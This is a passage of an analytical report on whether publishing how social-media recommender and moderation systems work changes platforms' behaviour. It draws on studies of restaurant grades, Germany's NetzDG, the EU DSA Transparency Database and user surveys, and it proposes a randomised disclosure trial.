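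Even the exact weights would not reveal the launch metric. If a change increases both viewing time and visits, a company will adopt it whichever of the two it wants to increase. The choice of metric affects the decision only when a change increases one and reduces the other. To infer the metric, an outsider would need the test results for many such changes, including those the company rejected, and few users see the rejected versions.

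## Whether disclosure gives users or creators the means to press for change

A published description can put pressure on a platform only if someone reads it, understands it and does something that harms the platform's revenue, user numbers or reputation. Ordinary users seldom do all three. Creators have more reason to study how a feed works, but they mostly respond by changing their own posts. Regulators, researchers and journalists are better placed to use disclosures, although platforms currently publish little that would help them.

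### The action cycle

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied eight American disclosure systems and used an "action cycle" to explain how they work. A law makes companies publish new information, users change what they do in light of it, and the companies notice and respond. A law can also have effects without achieving its aim. Shoppers might use nutrition labels to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, which would do little to prevent heart disease.

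The share of users who act on a disclosure shrinks quickly because some drop out at each step. If one in ten users read the description of a feed, half of those readers understood it, and a fifth of those who understood it then used the app less, only 1% of users would have acted.

According to Fung and colleagues, people use information if it helps them get something they want, if they can understand it, and if it reaches them when and where they make a choice. They also need a real choice. Rules that made American employers label hazardous substances had little impact, partly because workers could not easily change jobs or improve their conditions.

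Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure law before users do anything. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw their figures. A lack of visible user pressure therefore doesn't prove that a disclosure law has failed. But those manufacturers were about to publish embarrassing numbers, and a platform has much less to fear from publishing a statement like "We show you content you value".

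The law professors Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that laws requiring disclosure usually neither inform people nor improve their decisions. They blame the politics behind the laws, the incentives of the companies that must comply, and readers' limited ability to use what they receive. Ben-Shahar (2014), summarising their later book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". He criticises, among other things, the fine print that people click past, and Article 27 of the DSA puts the main parameters of recommender systems in the terms and conditions.

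The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two professors overreach and ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. Scholars on both sides have paid particular attention to one of these, the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants display in their windows.

### What made restaurant grades work

In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles. A month later the county decided that restaurants should display a card with an A, B or C from their latest inspection. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

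Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county made the hygiene grade cards compulsory at different times, apparently for reasons unrelated to their restaurants, which helped separate the effect of the cards from other changes. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. With them, an A grade raised revenue by about 5% compared with a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

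The last figure was important because scores could have risen if inspectors had just become more lenient. Later work has cast doubt on that figure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. In a reply with the same main title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California.

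Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue or inspection results, so the grades are still good evidence that customers will act on a disclosure and that businesses will try to score better, but weaker evidence that kitchens became cleaner. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start of the programme to 83% by 2003.

Descriptions of recommenders lack most of the features that made the grades easy to use:

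| | Restaurant grade | Description of a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A public inspector | The platform |
| Where people see it | In the window, before they go in | In the terms and conditions or on a help page |
| Form | One letter on a common scale | Prose in each platform's own terms |
| What counts as better | Nearly everyone prefers an A to a C | People disagree about what a feed should reward |
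| Alternatives | Often another restaurant nearby | Another app, usually without the same contacts and history |
| When it changes | After an inspection | When the platform revises the text, which it may not do when it changes the weights |

An advantage of feeds is that most of their users come back. The magazine Choices reports that restaurants with many tourists, who rarely return, tended to have worse hygiene because they had less to gain from a good reputation. A platform should care a great deal about its reputation among daily users, but those users cannot see what its ranking rewards, just as diners could not see into the kitchen.

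A simpler format alone would not fix this. Fung and colleagues say that ratings depend on broad agreement about what is good, and people agree more easily on clean kitchens than on how much a feed should reward a reply. The nearest equivalent to a hygiene grade might be a comparison of how users rate different feeds, based on the independent surveys that Moehring and colleagues propose. People could then compare feeds without having to understand scoring weights.

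### Few readers, and some reassured ones

In 2020 the European Commission asked the public whether they could find out why platforms recommended things to them. Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, counted 583 answers that called the information insufficient and 58 that called it partly or fully sufficient. People who had looked for explanations often found them too vague or too hard to understand. The respondents chose to take part in the consultation, so they were probably more critical than the average user, and they answered before the DSA existed. But vagueness is still a problem in the texts platforms publish now.

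Few people seem to read even the rules meant to protect them. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) surveyed Chinese users in December 2021, shortly before the Algorithm Provisions took effect. Only 8% had read any of the relevant laws, and 31% knew nothing about them. About 65% knew little or nothing about what companies' algorithms did and why. Yet 93% wanted companies to explain their algorithms, 54% in simple terms and 38% in detail. People may want explanations without going looking for them.

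In the doctoral thesis *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) reports that Facebook's page on the main parameters of its notification system appeared blank until an update in March 2025. Facebook's users would take much longer to notice a blank help page than a restaurant's customers would take to notice a blank grade card.

Explanations can also reduce the pressure for change. Ruohonen cites earlier research in which greater transparency made people more satisfied with recommender systems and more trusting of them. He objects that a system can violate people's privacy even if they have stopped worrying about it. Similarly, an explanation that convinces users their feed serves them well will make them less likely to complain, whether or not it is true.

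In Xu and Cheng's survey, 76% of the people who knew more about algorithms thought that algorithms posed a risk to users' interests, compared with 82% of those who knew less. This small difference may reflect age rather than knowledge, since younger users both knew more about algorithms and were more relaxed about them. But it doesn't support the idea that better-informed users will be angrier.

People may also not realise there is anything to look up. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) concludes that a post's position affects how people engage with it without their noticing, and recommends clearer explanations of ranking. Someone who doesn't notice the influence has little reason to open a page about it, so an explanation would probably have to appear in the feed itself.

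### From concern to action

Nearly 80% of Xu and Cheng's respondents thought that companies' algorithms could harm users' interests, but only 7% wanted everyone to see the same advertisements. Most seem to dislike the risks of personalisation without wanting to give it up.

In a survey by Xu and Cheng, over 45% of respondents said they switched off personalised recommendations to protect themselves. Platforms would certainly notice if almost half of all users did this, but the figure is probably much too high. Xu and Cheng sent out 15 million questionnaires and received 6,941 valid answers, or about one for every 2,200 sent. The behaviour was also self-reported, and in answer to another question only 29% wanted to turn off product recommendations based on their personal characteristics.

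Respondents were more willing to act on prices, with 55% saying they would use a company less or stop using it for a while if they discovered it was charging them a different price from other people. Users can see that a higher price is bad for them, but they cannot see when a recommender gives more weight to viewing time, and some may like the result.

Few experiments seem to show some users a real platform's description of its feed and then measure whether they change their settings. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) is a registered trial that comes close. The researchers planned to randomly divide 1,200 Douyin users into three groups of 400. One group would first read that switching off personalisation can help prevent overuse, and a week later that it can broaden their sources of information.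 Another would receive the same messages in the opposite order, and the third would receive unrelated text of similar length. Participants would send screenshots of their settings, so the researchers would not have to rely on self-reports.

The trial should be able to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in the share of users who switch personalisation off. Gao and colleagues also planned to ask why some people switch it back on, and to survey participants again four weeks after the main study. The registry lists no results. Even a large effect would not show that ordinary disclosures work, because the trial's messages give people a reason to change a particular setting, while platforms' descriptions mostly explain how the system operates.

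Fabbri's thesis includes user studies of better controls. He and his colleagues built a short-video platform where people could use sliders to choose the topics and variety of their recommendations, and could set how many videos came from each of two algorithms. They recorded which controls participants used and asked whether the controls helped them understand the recommendations, how much effort the controls took and how satisfied they were. In a later study, pop-up pages guided participants through each control.

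This design is well suited to finding out what people can do with good controls. It cannot show whether people would find and use those controls on Instagram without a guided introduction, or how a company would respond, since no company was losing advertising income when participants changed their settings.

An earlier experiment suggests that switching off personalisation could lead people to use a platform less and think worse of it. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers gave one group of Douyin users an incentive to switch off personalisation for four weeks and another group an incentive to stop using the app. Afterwards, the first group used Douyin significantly less than a control group and had a lower opinion of it. The second group's later use did not change significantly. Because the researchers rewarded people for switching personalisation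 off, the experiment does not show how many would do so unprompted.

If people who switch off personalisation use an app less, the setting gives them some power over the platform, but the platform also has a reason to make the setting hard to find or to keep switching personalisation back on. In the Amsterdam case, it took a lawsuit to get an order against Meta over both practices.

Platforms can detect tiny changes in use by comparing two versions of a feed. The effect of a published description is harder to measure because everyone can read it from the same day, which leaves no comparison group. Fung and colleagues give the example of a cereal maker that blames falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers want less sugar. A platform that lost users after publishing its main parameters might likewise never link the loss to the disclosure.

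Users can identify the problem more directly by complaining within an app, but this may not achieve much either. In Xu and Cheng's survey, two thirds of the people who had reported harmful content said they did not see less of it afterwards.

### Creators as readers

Creators who earn their living from a feed have much more to gain than viewers from learning how it works. The weights that X published in August 2026 attracted so much attention that the developers clarified them the next day, but the clarification did not change X's ranking.

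Creators can respond to a published weight by adapting to it or by campaigning against it. Adapting is usually the better choice for each individual creator. Someone who learns that X values copying a link as much as 40 likes can immediately start asking followers to copy the link. A creator who refuses on principle may lose reach to others who ask, and one who leaves the platform loses an audience that took years to build. Most creators would have to act together to put pressure on a company.

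Large organisations have more influence, but they may not need a disclosure. European political parties complained to Facebook about its 2018 ranking change after inferring from the performance of their own posts that attacks did better. Disclosure of the exact ranking weights would have strengthened their complaint, because Facebook could not then have disputed what it was rewarding.

Creators who adapt to a disclosure can also force a platform to change its ranking, though not necessarily in a way anyone wanted. If every creator asks viewers to copy a post's link, link copying will become a weaker sign that a post is good, and the platform will have a reason to give it less weight. Companies often cite this kind of gaming as a reason for secrecy.

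### When publishing the rule helps the company

Gaming a published rule does not always hurt the company that published it. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a mathematical model of a firm that hires workers at a fixed wage. The firm wants talented applicants but cannot see talent directly. It can see education, which makes people more productive, and a feature that is merely more common among talented people, such as wearing glasses.

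In the model, a worker's value to the firm is:

value = α (if talented) + β (if educated)

An applicant's talent is worth more to the firm than the wage, but education alone is worth less. Education costs talented people less than others, while anyone can get glasses for almost nothing. Applicants don't know that glasses matter if the firm keeps its hiring rule secret, but they all get a pair if the firm publishes it.

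An invented example shows how this can benefit the firm. Suppose there are 100 applicants, half of them talented, and the wage is 10. Talent is worth 16 to the firm and education 4. Education costs a talented applicant 3 and each of the others 9. Forty of the 50 talented applicants wear glasses, as do 10 of the others.

With a secret rule, the firm can hire the 50 people who wear glasses and gain 40 × 16 − 50 × 10 = 140. Nobody has a reason to get an education. A talented applicant already has an 80% chance of a job, so education could raise their expected pay by at most 2, which is less than its cost of 3. For other applicants, education could add at most 8 and would cost 9. This is one of several stable outcomes in the model.

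Once the firm publishes the rule, glasses no longer distinguish one applicant from another. An average applicant without education is worth 8, so the firm will not hire them at a wage of 10. Everyone therefore gets an education, which raises the average value to 12. The firm then hires all 100 people, for a gain of 200. The last column of the table shows what happens if education costs everyone more than the wage.

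| | Secret rule | Published rule, affordable education | Published rule, education too costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's total gain | 140 | 200 | 0 |
| Average gain of a talented applicant | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Average gain of another applicant | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Publication helps the firm when it pushes applicants to invest in something the firm values, but harms it when it makes a useful clue worthless and applicants cannot afford to improve in another way. Applicants are worse off in both cases. Wang and colleagues find that the firm and the applicants usually prefer opposite policies, though both can gain if education is moderately expensive and costs the two groups of applicants similar amounts. They also find that a firm may have more reason to publish a clue that predicts talent well, because talented applicants who can rely on it have less reason to invest in education.

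On a video app, glasses might correspond to a fashionable hashtag, and education to the work of making a video people watch to the end. Publishing a rule that rewards the hashtag would make the hashtag useless as a signal, but could push creators to put more work into their videos. However, "better" in this model means better for the company. If a platform wants more viewing time, disclosure could make creators more skilled at keeping people in the app, whether or not viewers are glad of it later.

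The example differs from feeds in other ways too. The firm could hire everyone, but only one video can be first in a feed, so creators might all work harder and end up in the same positions. Wang and colleagues also assume that the firm publishes its complete rule, including the weights. Among the large platforms, only X has come close to doing that. A vague description gives creators less to exploit but also less reason to improve.

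### The "paper tiger" argument

In *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* (2022), the economist Oliver Budzinski and the legal scholar Madlen Karg doubt that the DSA's transparency duties will achieve much. They start from the fact that people need recommenders because there is far too much content to look through. Most users consider only the first four or five suggestions and stop when they find something good enough. This is sensible for choosing a song or a short video, since searching for the best one would take more effort than it is worth.

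It would also make little sense for users to study the ranking. To notice that a feed was gradually getting worse, they would have to keep comparing it with other services, and even then the drawbacks of switching might outweigh the benefits. Users also cannot tell from the main parameters whether the system favours, for example, certain political views, because everyone sees a different feed. Budzinski and Karg conclude that the disclosure duties may turn out to be a "paper tiger", or an annoyance if platforms use pop-ups to make people read the disclosures.

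They are also sceptical about the feed without profiling that very large platforms must offer. They expect platforms to fill it with whatever is most popular, so everyone who chooses it sees much the same content. A well-designed version could help some users without bothering the rest.

Budzinski and Karg's argument is theoretical and was made before these duties applied to platforms, but it fits the survey evidence that many people are worried and few have read the rules. It is most convincing for everyday scrolling. They accept that people put more effort into important choices, and a parent choosing a child's first video app might well read a short comparison.

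Defenders of the DSA can reply that most users don't need to read the disclosures if a few capable people do. Fung and colleagues describe how environmental groups turned data on toxic pollution into rankings of factories that people could search by postcode, and how consumer magazines rank products by safety. Journalists and researchers could do the same for feeds. Budzinski and Karg themselves see the DSA's provision of platform data to approved researchers as an improvement, since it could reveal patterns no single user can see.

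This reply is good, but it supports a kind of disclosure that platforms don't currently provide. The environmental groups could compare figures for each factory, but a journalist cannot use seven platforms' lists of "signals" to rank the platforms by how much they reward viewing time. Specific claims would be more useful even to people who never read them, because outsiders could test them and publicise any that were false.

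Regulators depend less on publication, since they can demand information directly. Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* reports that a CAC official said the agency would inspect platforms regularly and urge them to keep refining their algorithms. Platforms in China have reason to respond even if no user reads the published descriptions.

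## Studies of platforms before and after reporting duties

If outside pressure or inspection works, platforms should behave differently once a reporting duty begins. Studies of such duties have found changes in what platforms report and, in Germany, a fall in hateful posts on Twitter. No published study seems to have measured a change in how a platform ranks content as a result of a disclosure about its recommender.

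### Complaint figures under Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect on 1 January 2018. It required social networks with more than two million users in the country to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and gave them up to seven days for less obvious cases. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report on those complaints every six months. The maximum fine was €50 million.

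The 2018 figures below come from *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019), and the 2022 figures come from HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse.

| Complaints reported | Jan–Jun 2018 | Jul–Dec 2018 | Jan–Jun 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 | 829,370 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 | Not given |
| Facebook | 886 | 500 | 170,233 |

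In 2018 Facebook had more users than Twitter or YouTube but received by far the fewest NetzDG complaints. Heldt attributes the low number to where Facebook put its complaint form. Twitter and YouTube let users choose a NetzDG complaint while flagging a post, but Facebook users had to find a separate form through a link beside the company's legal information. That form warned them that a false statement could be punishable.

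The justice ministry also blamed a complicated, hard-to-find form, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*. The center gives Facebook's figure as 1,704, probably because it counts posts rather than complaints, and one complaint can cover several posts.

Heldt compares platforms under the same law, so the main threat to this explanation is that the platforms differ in other ways. Twitter reported about 300 times as many complaints as Facebook. It may well have had more unlawful posts per user, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the form.

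The removal rates also fit this explanation, since Facebook's hidden form may have discouraged everyone except people with strong cases. According to the Counter Extremism Project, Facebook removed 21.2% of what users reported in early 2018, and Twitter removed 10.8%. By early 2022, when Facebook was receiving far more complaints, its rate had fallen to 13.4% and Twitter's had risen to 14.3%.

Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020), in *Regulating transparency?*, compared how Facebook and Twitter designed their complaint tools and reports. They argue that a company can manage what a disclosure reveals by how it provides and frames the data. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice took action against Facebook over its compliance with the transparency rules. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, report that Facebook was fined €5 million for an erroneous report, the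 only fine under the law that had become final by September 2021.

The numbers reported under the duty therefore depended heavily on a design choice the companies made themselves. A platform could have halved the number of complaints it received by moving a button, without any change in what people posted or what it removed.

### Whether the German law reduced hateful posts

Two groups of economists avoided this problem by studying the posts instead of the reports. Both used a Google tool that scores how abusive a text is.

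Andres and Slivko compared followers of the far-right AfD in Germany with followers of its Austrian counterpart, the FPÖ, whom the law did not cover. They collected more than 160,000 tweets about migration and religion from July 2016 to June 2019. After the law took effect, the intensity of hate in the German tweets fell by about two percentage points relative to the Austrian ones, or 6% to 11% of the average. The number of hateful tweets fell by 11%, about one fewer per user every three months. Tweets on other topics did not change.

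Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared users within Germany, starting with 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". Tweets by the quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law became 19% less toxic relative to those of other users. The fall for AfD followers was 5%. Offline, attacks on refugees fell slightly more in areas with more AfD followers on Facebook.

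The 19% figure is probably too high. Jiménez Durán and colleagues chose these users because their earlier tweets were unusually toxic, and people chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average next time. Someone who had posted only two tweets, both angry, would probably have looked calmer later with or without the law. The 5% figure is more reliable because it depends on whom people followed, and it is closer to Andres and Slivko's result.

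Politics is another possible cause. Jiménez Durán and colleagues start their "after" period on 1 October 2017, a week after a federal election in which the AfD first entered parliament, and people may have become less hostile once the campaign ended. In the other study, the FPÖ joined Austria's government in December 2017, just before the German law took full effect. This could have changed the tone of the party's followers and so distorted the comparison.

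Neither study had access to tweets that had already disappeared, so a fall in visible hate could mean that Twitter deleted more of it, that users wrote less of it, or both. Andres and Slivko think users mostly censored themselves, while Jiménez Durán and colleagues expect that both happened.

Even if the law caused the whole fall, the studies can't show that reporting contributed to it, because the law also gave Twitter a removal deadline, a new complaint option and the risk of large fines. The comparison with Austrian users captures only the combined effect of all four measures. The fines and the deadline seem more likely causes than reporting, because they gave Twitter a direct reason to delete posts.

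Under the law, a large network with fewer than 100 complaints a year had to remove unlawful posts but did not have to publish reports. Researchers could in theory separate the effects of the two duties by comparing networks just above and just below that threshold. But the big platforms were all far above it, and a company could lower its own count by hiding the complaint form.

Heldt, who used the platforms' reports, concluded that the law had not really affected moderation. Andres and Slivko reply that the reports understate its effect, because platforms prefer to delete posts under their own rules and then don't count them as NetzDG removals. Heldt also says that all three platforms checked a reported post against their own guidelines first, and considered German law only if the post passed. The published figures were therefore a poor guide even to the removals the law was meant to increase.

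Another chance to separate the effects of the deadline from those of reporting came when the DSA replaced the German law. The DSA kept a duty to publish reports. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, point out that it sets no 24-hour deadline and only requires platforms to act "expeditiously". If German removals then slowed compared with those in countries that never had a deadline, this would suggest the deadline had mattered. If they stayed just as fast, reporting might be part of the reason, but so might habit or the DSA's other duties.

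Such a study would face two practical problems. Platforms have measured their speed in different ways, so the old and new figures may not be comparable. And *Trading nuance for scale?* found that platforms applied 99% of their moderation decisions uniformly across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area, so there is little difference between countries to study.

### What the EU's Transparency Database contains

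The DSA requires online platforms to send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" for each decision to restrict a post or an account. The Commission publishes these statements in the DSA Transparency Database, which opened on 25 September 2023. Very large platforms had to use it from the start, and other platforms from 17 February 2024.

In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined the 131 million statements that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. More than half came from Google Shopping. Platforms cited breaches of their own terms of service for 99.8% of the decisions and illegality for 0.2%.

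The explanations were mostly standard text. The field for the facts behind a decision allows 5,000 characters. Facebook and Instagram filled it with one of two sentences, one for posts and one for accounts, stating that the content or account "was determined to violate terms of use". TikTok gave the same short sentence in 98.5% of its statements. The database recorded a vast number of decisions, but usually with too little detail to tell why a platform had made any particular one.

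Kaushal and colleagues also reported that platforms took an average of 457.9 days to act on posts from before the launch and 3.9 days to act on later ones. They suggest that platforms may have been preparing to comply, but the averages would have differed greatly even if platforms had not changed. Because the sample ended on 28 November, a post published after the launch could be at most 64 days old when the platform acted on it, whereas an earlier post could be ten years old.

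Removal speed is hard to estimate even with a full year of data. Truong and colleagues used statements from 2024 to estimate how long platforms took to remove half of the illegal posts they eventually took down. For TikTok, they got 4 days with one curve-fitting method and 1,221 days with another that gave more weight to slow cases. A before-and-after study could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

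The database contains a little information about how platforms rank content, because they must report when they demote a post. In the November 2023 sample, only 0.08% of visibility restrictions were labelled "demoted", nearly all of them from Facebook. Another 8% were labelled "other", and almost all of these were limits on recommendation or distribution, such as "Video not eligible for recommendation in the For You feed". A search for the "demoted" label alone would therefore have missed about 99% of the demotions.

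Even if every label were accurate, the database would leave out most of what determines a feed. For example, if a platform doubled the weight on viewing time, millions of posts would lose reach, but this would add no entries to the database.

### Whether the database agrees with platforms' own reports

Platforms must also publish transparency reports with totals, which researchers can compare with the individual statements. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) made this comparison for the 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and found that a significant share of the data was inconsistent. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database.

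Some reports were internally inconsistent. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) added up the categories in Instagram's first four reports. Instagram reported 76.3 million removals in total in the first, but the listed categories added up to only 4.9 million. The remaining 71.4 million were unnamed "other violations".

By the fourth report, the unexplained part had fallen from 94% of the total to about 2%. Much of the drop came in the second report, when Instagram began to list spam separately. Sekwenz and colleagues did not test whether the law, criticism or a new internal system caused the change in reporting.

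Over the same four reports, Instagram's total removals fell from 76.3 million to 6.8 million. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that Instagram became more tolerant or that its users behaved better, because most of the second total was spam, which can rise and fall with a few large campaigns. Instagram also merged several categories in the fourth report, such as drugs and firearms, so readers can't follow those separately across all four.

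The European Commission tried to solve such problems by requiring a common template from 1 July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports under the new rules against 630 million statements in the database. All eight platforms still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. Trujillo and colleagues estimated that there could be only about 28.5 million users, even counting every active company and a generous allowance for foreign visitors.

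These audits are good at finding errors, because two contradictory figures can't both be right, but they can't detect a false figure that a platform repeats in both places. They are less useful for judging the effect of the reporting duty, since nobody has comparable records of individual decisions from before the database opened.

### Changes since the database opened

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked for changes while the reporting duty was in force. They first studied 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 to see whether eight platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament election in June. The number of decisions and the time platforms took to make them showed no clear shift linked to the election. The one convincing exception was a wave of LinkedIn decisions in September about election misinformation in comments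 posted in July.

Several platforms had described special election measures in their official risk assessments. The platforms may have exaggerated, but some measures would not appear in the database even if they were real. Hiring election specialists, for example, might not increase the number of removals. And if a platform had reduced the reach of all political posts through its general ranking formula, it would probably not have filed any statements about the change.

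Tessa and colleagues also compared the database's first 100 days with 100 days about ten months later. On average, platforms used a vague category called "scope of platform service" for 42.68% of decisions in the first period and 41.04% in the second. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. X continued to report that people made 99% of its decisions and that it acted on posts with no delay, which is hard to believe.

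Publishing poor data for a year while researchers and regulators watched therefore did little to improve the data. This comparison is more reliable than the one between old and new posts because both periods are the same length. But the reporting duty already applied in both periods, so the comparison doesn't show how platforms would have behaved without it.

The effect of appeals on content decisions is clearer. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years after users challenged them. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that this was about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested within the platforms. Some of the contested decisions had reduced a post's visibility, so some of the reversals presumably restored it.

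Disclosure may have helped, since people can more easily contest a decision when the platform tells them about it and explains why. But the DSA also gave users a right to appeal, and platforms had reversed some decisions on appeal before the law. Without figures from before the law, the 50 million reversals can't be credited to the DSA, let alone to its disclosure rules. A successful appeal also corrects only one decision and doesn't change the general ranking formula.

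### Voluntary reports, company rankings and Australia's notices

Companies published transparency reports long before these laws. Kaushal and colleagues date the practice to about 2010, when Google began disclosing government requests, and say Twitter followed in 2012. Civil society groups later wrote the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard for what such reports should contain. Trujillo and colleagues cite a 2023 study that compared platforms' reports with these principles and found large differences in what companies disclosed and how much detail they gave.

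The growth of voluntary reports shows that companies will sometimes publish more without a law requiring it. This growth is weak evidence that reporting changes what companies do, because they choose whether to report, when to start and which figures to include. A company that had already decided to improve its moderation would have good reason to start publishing at the same time.

Repeated rankings can add some pressure on companies. Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme, has scored large technology companies over several years on their published commitments and policies on privacy and free expression. It asks the same questions about every company, so a rising score can show that a company has begun to disclose more. But the score is based mainly on what companies publish, so a company could raise it by improving its policy page without changing its feed. The questions also change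 between editions, so a researcher would have to rescore the old documents to be sure of a trend.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, uses a more direct method. It can legally require companies to answer specific questions, and it publishes summaries of their answers. In 2024 it ordered Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to report every six months for two years on how they tackle child sexual abuse material. If a company first says that it does not scan for known abuse images on one service and later says that it does, the two reports record a change in conduct.

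Answers to these notices are more informative than a general description because a company has to answer the question it is asked. However, the answers are self-reported, and there is no comparison group. Australia was introducing binding industry standards during the same period, and the companies also faced pressure in other countries, so the notices may not have caused some of the changes that appear in the answers.

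These notices mainly concern finding and reporting abuse, but a regulator could use the same format for recommenders. It could ask a platform every six months which metrics were decisive in its ten largest ranking changes. Even if the answers did not change the platform's behaviour, they would give researchers a record of ranking conduct that they currently lack.

### The missing evidence on ranking conduct

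The closest work on the effect of explaining a recommender is theoretical. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) models a platform that can influence shoppers through which product it displays prominently and what it recommends. In the model, the platform gains when shoppers know how the recommendation algorithm works, but the shoppers may be worse off. In some cases, shoppers benefit when only the display algorithm is transparent, but lose that benefit when the recommendation algorithm is transparent too.

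The model does not estimate how large these effects would be on a real platform, but it is a reason not to assume that a change in ranking after a disclosure would be an improvement. A study would need to measure effects on users as well as changes in ranking.

A before-and-after comparison alone would not show whether a disclosure changed a platform's feed, because platforms change their feeds all the time. If TikTok altered its ranking a month after publishing a new description, the cause could be a competitor, an engineering project or a change in what people were posting. Researchers would need to know how the feed would have changed without the description.

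The DSA applied to very large platforms about six months before it applied to smaller ones, which made it possible to compare the two groups. But the very large platforms also had extra duties, such as audits, and a difference between the groups could have come from those duties or from the platforms' size.

A comparison between countries would hold the platform constant. The UK is outside the DSA, but its data protection law still lets people request their own records. Researchers could ask users in the EU and the UK to donate viewing histories that cover the months before and after the DSA began to apply, if the platforms still keep them. They could then show people samples of the recommended videos and ask which were worth watching. In this invented example, the feed improved in both places:

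| Recommended videos rated "worth watching" | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU users | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| UK users | 42% | 46% | +4 points |

The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes, or 2 points. Someone who looked only at the EU would have credited the law with all 6 points. The calculation assumes that the two feeds would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers could check this by seeing whether the feeds had changed by similar amounts over the year or so before the law.

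This study could still miss a real effect. A company might change its ranking everywhere because of an EU disclosure, since running one system is cheaper than running two. UK users would then get the same improvement as EU users, and the estimated effect would be zero. The study also couldn't separate the effect of the published description from the effects of the DSA's other duties.

### A trial that could settle the question

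A regulator could isolate the effect of publication by requiring every platform to file the same information but publishing only some of it at first. The filings would need to include dated scoring weights and launch metrics, not just a list of signals.

The trial could work like this:

1. For a year, every platform files its weights and launch metrics in confidence each month, and researchers record the feeds of volunteers and test accounts.
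2. The regulator then chooses half of the platforms at random and publishes their filings.
3. Filing and recording continue for another year or two while the other half stays confidential.
4. Researchers compare how much the weights, metrics and users' ratings changed in the two groups.

If the published group changed more, publication would be the likely cause, since platforms were assigned to the groups at random. If both groups changed by similar amounts, the cause could be filing, the regulator's attention or something unrelated to the trial. To find out whether filing had an effect, the regulator would also need a comparison with platforms or countries not yet required to file.

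Although there are few large platforms, a study could still detect a large, consistent effect. Suppose four of eight platforms published disclosures, and all four changed more than any of the other four. The probability of that pattern arising by luck would be 1 in 70, or about 1.4%, because there are 70 ways to choose four platforms out of eight. With six platforms, split three and three, it would be 1 in 20. A small or uneven effect would be much harder to detect.

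The regulator could get more cases by randomising recommenders instead of companies, since Meta alone runs many of them. But if bad publicity about one of Meta's recommenders led it to change all of them, the comparison would hide the effect.

Anticipation could also hide it, because a platform that expected its weights to be published next year might change them now. The confidential group would therefore need a long period, ideally several years, in which platforms did not expect publication. Recording should also begin before the regulator announces the trial.

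Inspectors would need to compare the filings with the live settings. They could also check the filings against the recorded feeds, because a large reported change that changed no one's feed would be suspicious.

This trial would be difficult to run in the EU. Article 27 already requires all platforms to publish their main parameters, so the regulator could not keep half of those descriptions secret. It would have to test a disclosure that no platform has to make yet, such as the weights or the launch metrics, and would probably need new legislation to do so.

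## Cases in which platforms changed their recommenders

No regulator seems to have run such a trial. The remaining evidence comes from a few cases in which a platform changed its feed, promised to change it, or faced pressure from a regulator or court to change it. In most of these cases, an official instruction, the threat of a fine or the company's own research explains what happened at least as well as a published description does. Disclosure to regulators seems to have mattered more than disclosure to users, mainly because regulators can demand internal documents.

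### China's campaign of 2024 and 2025

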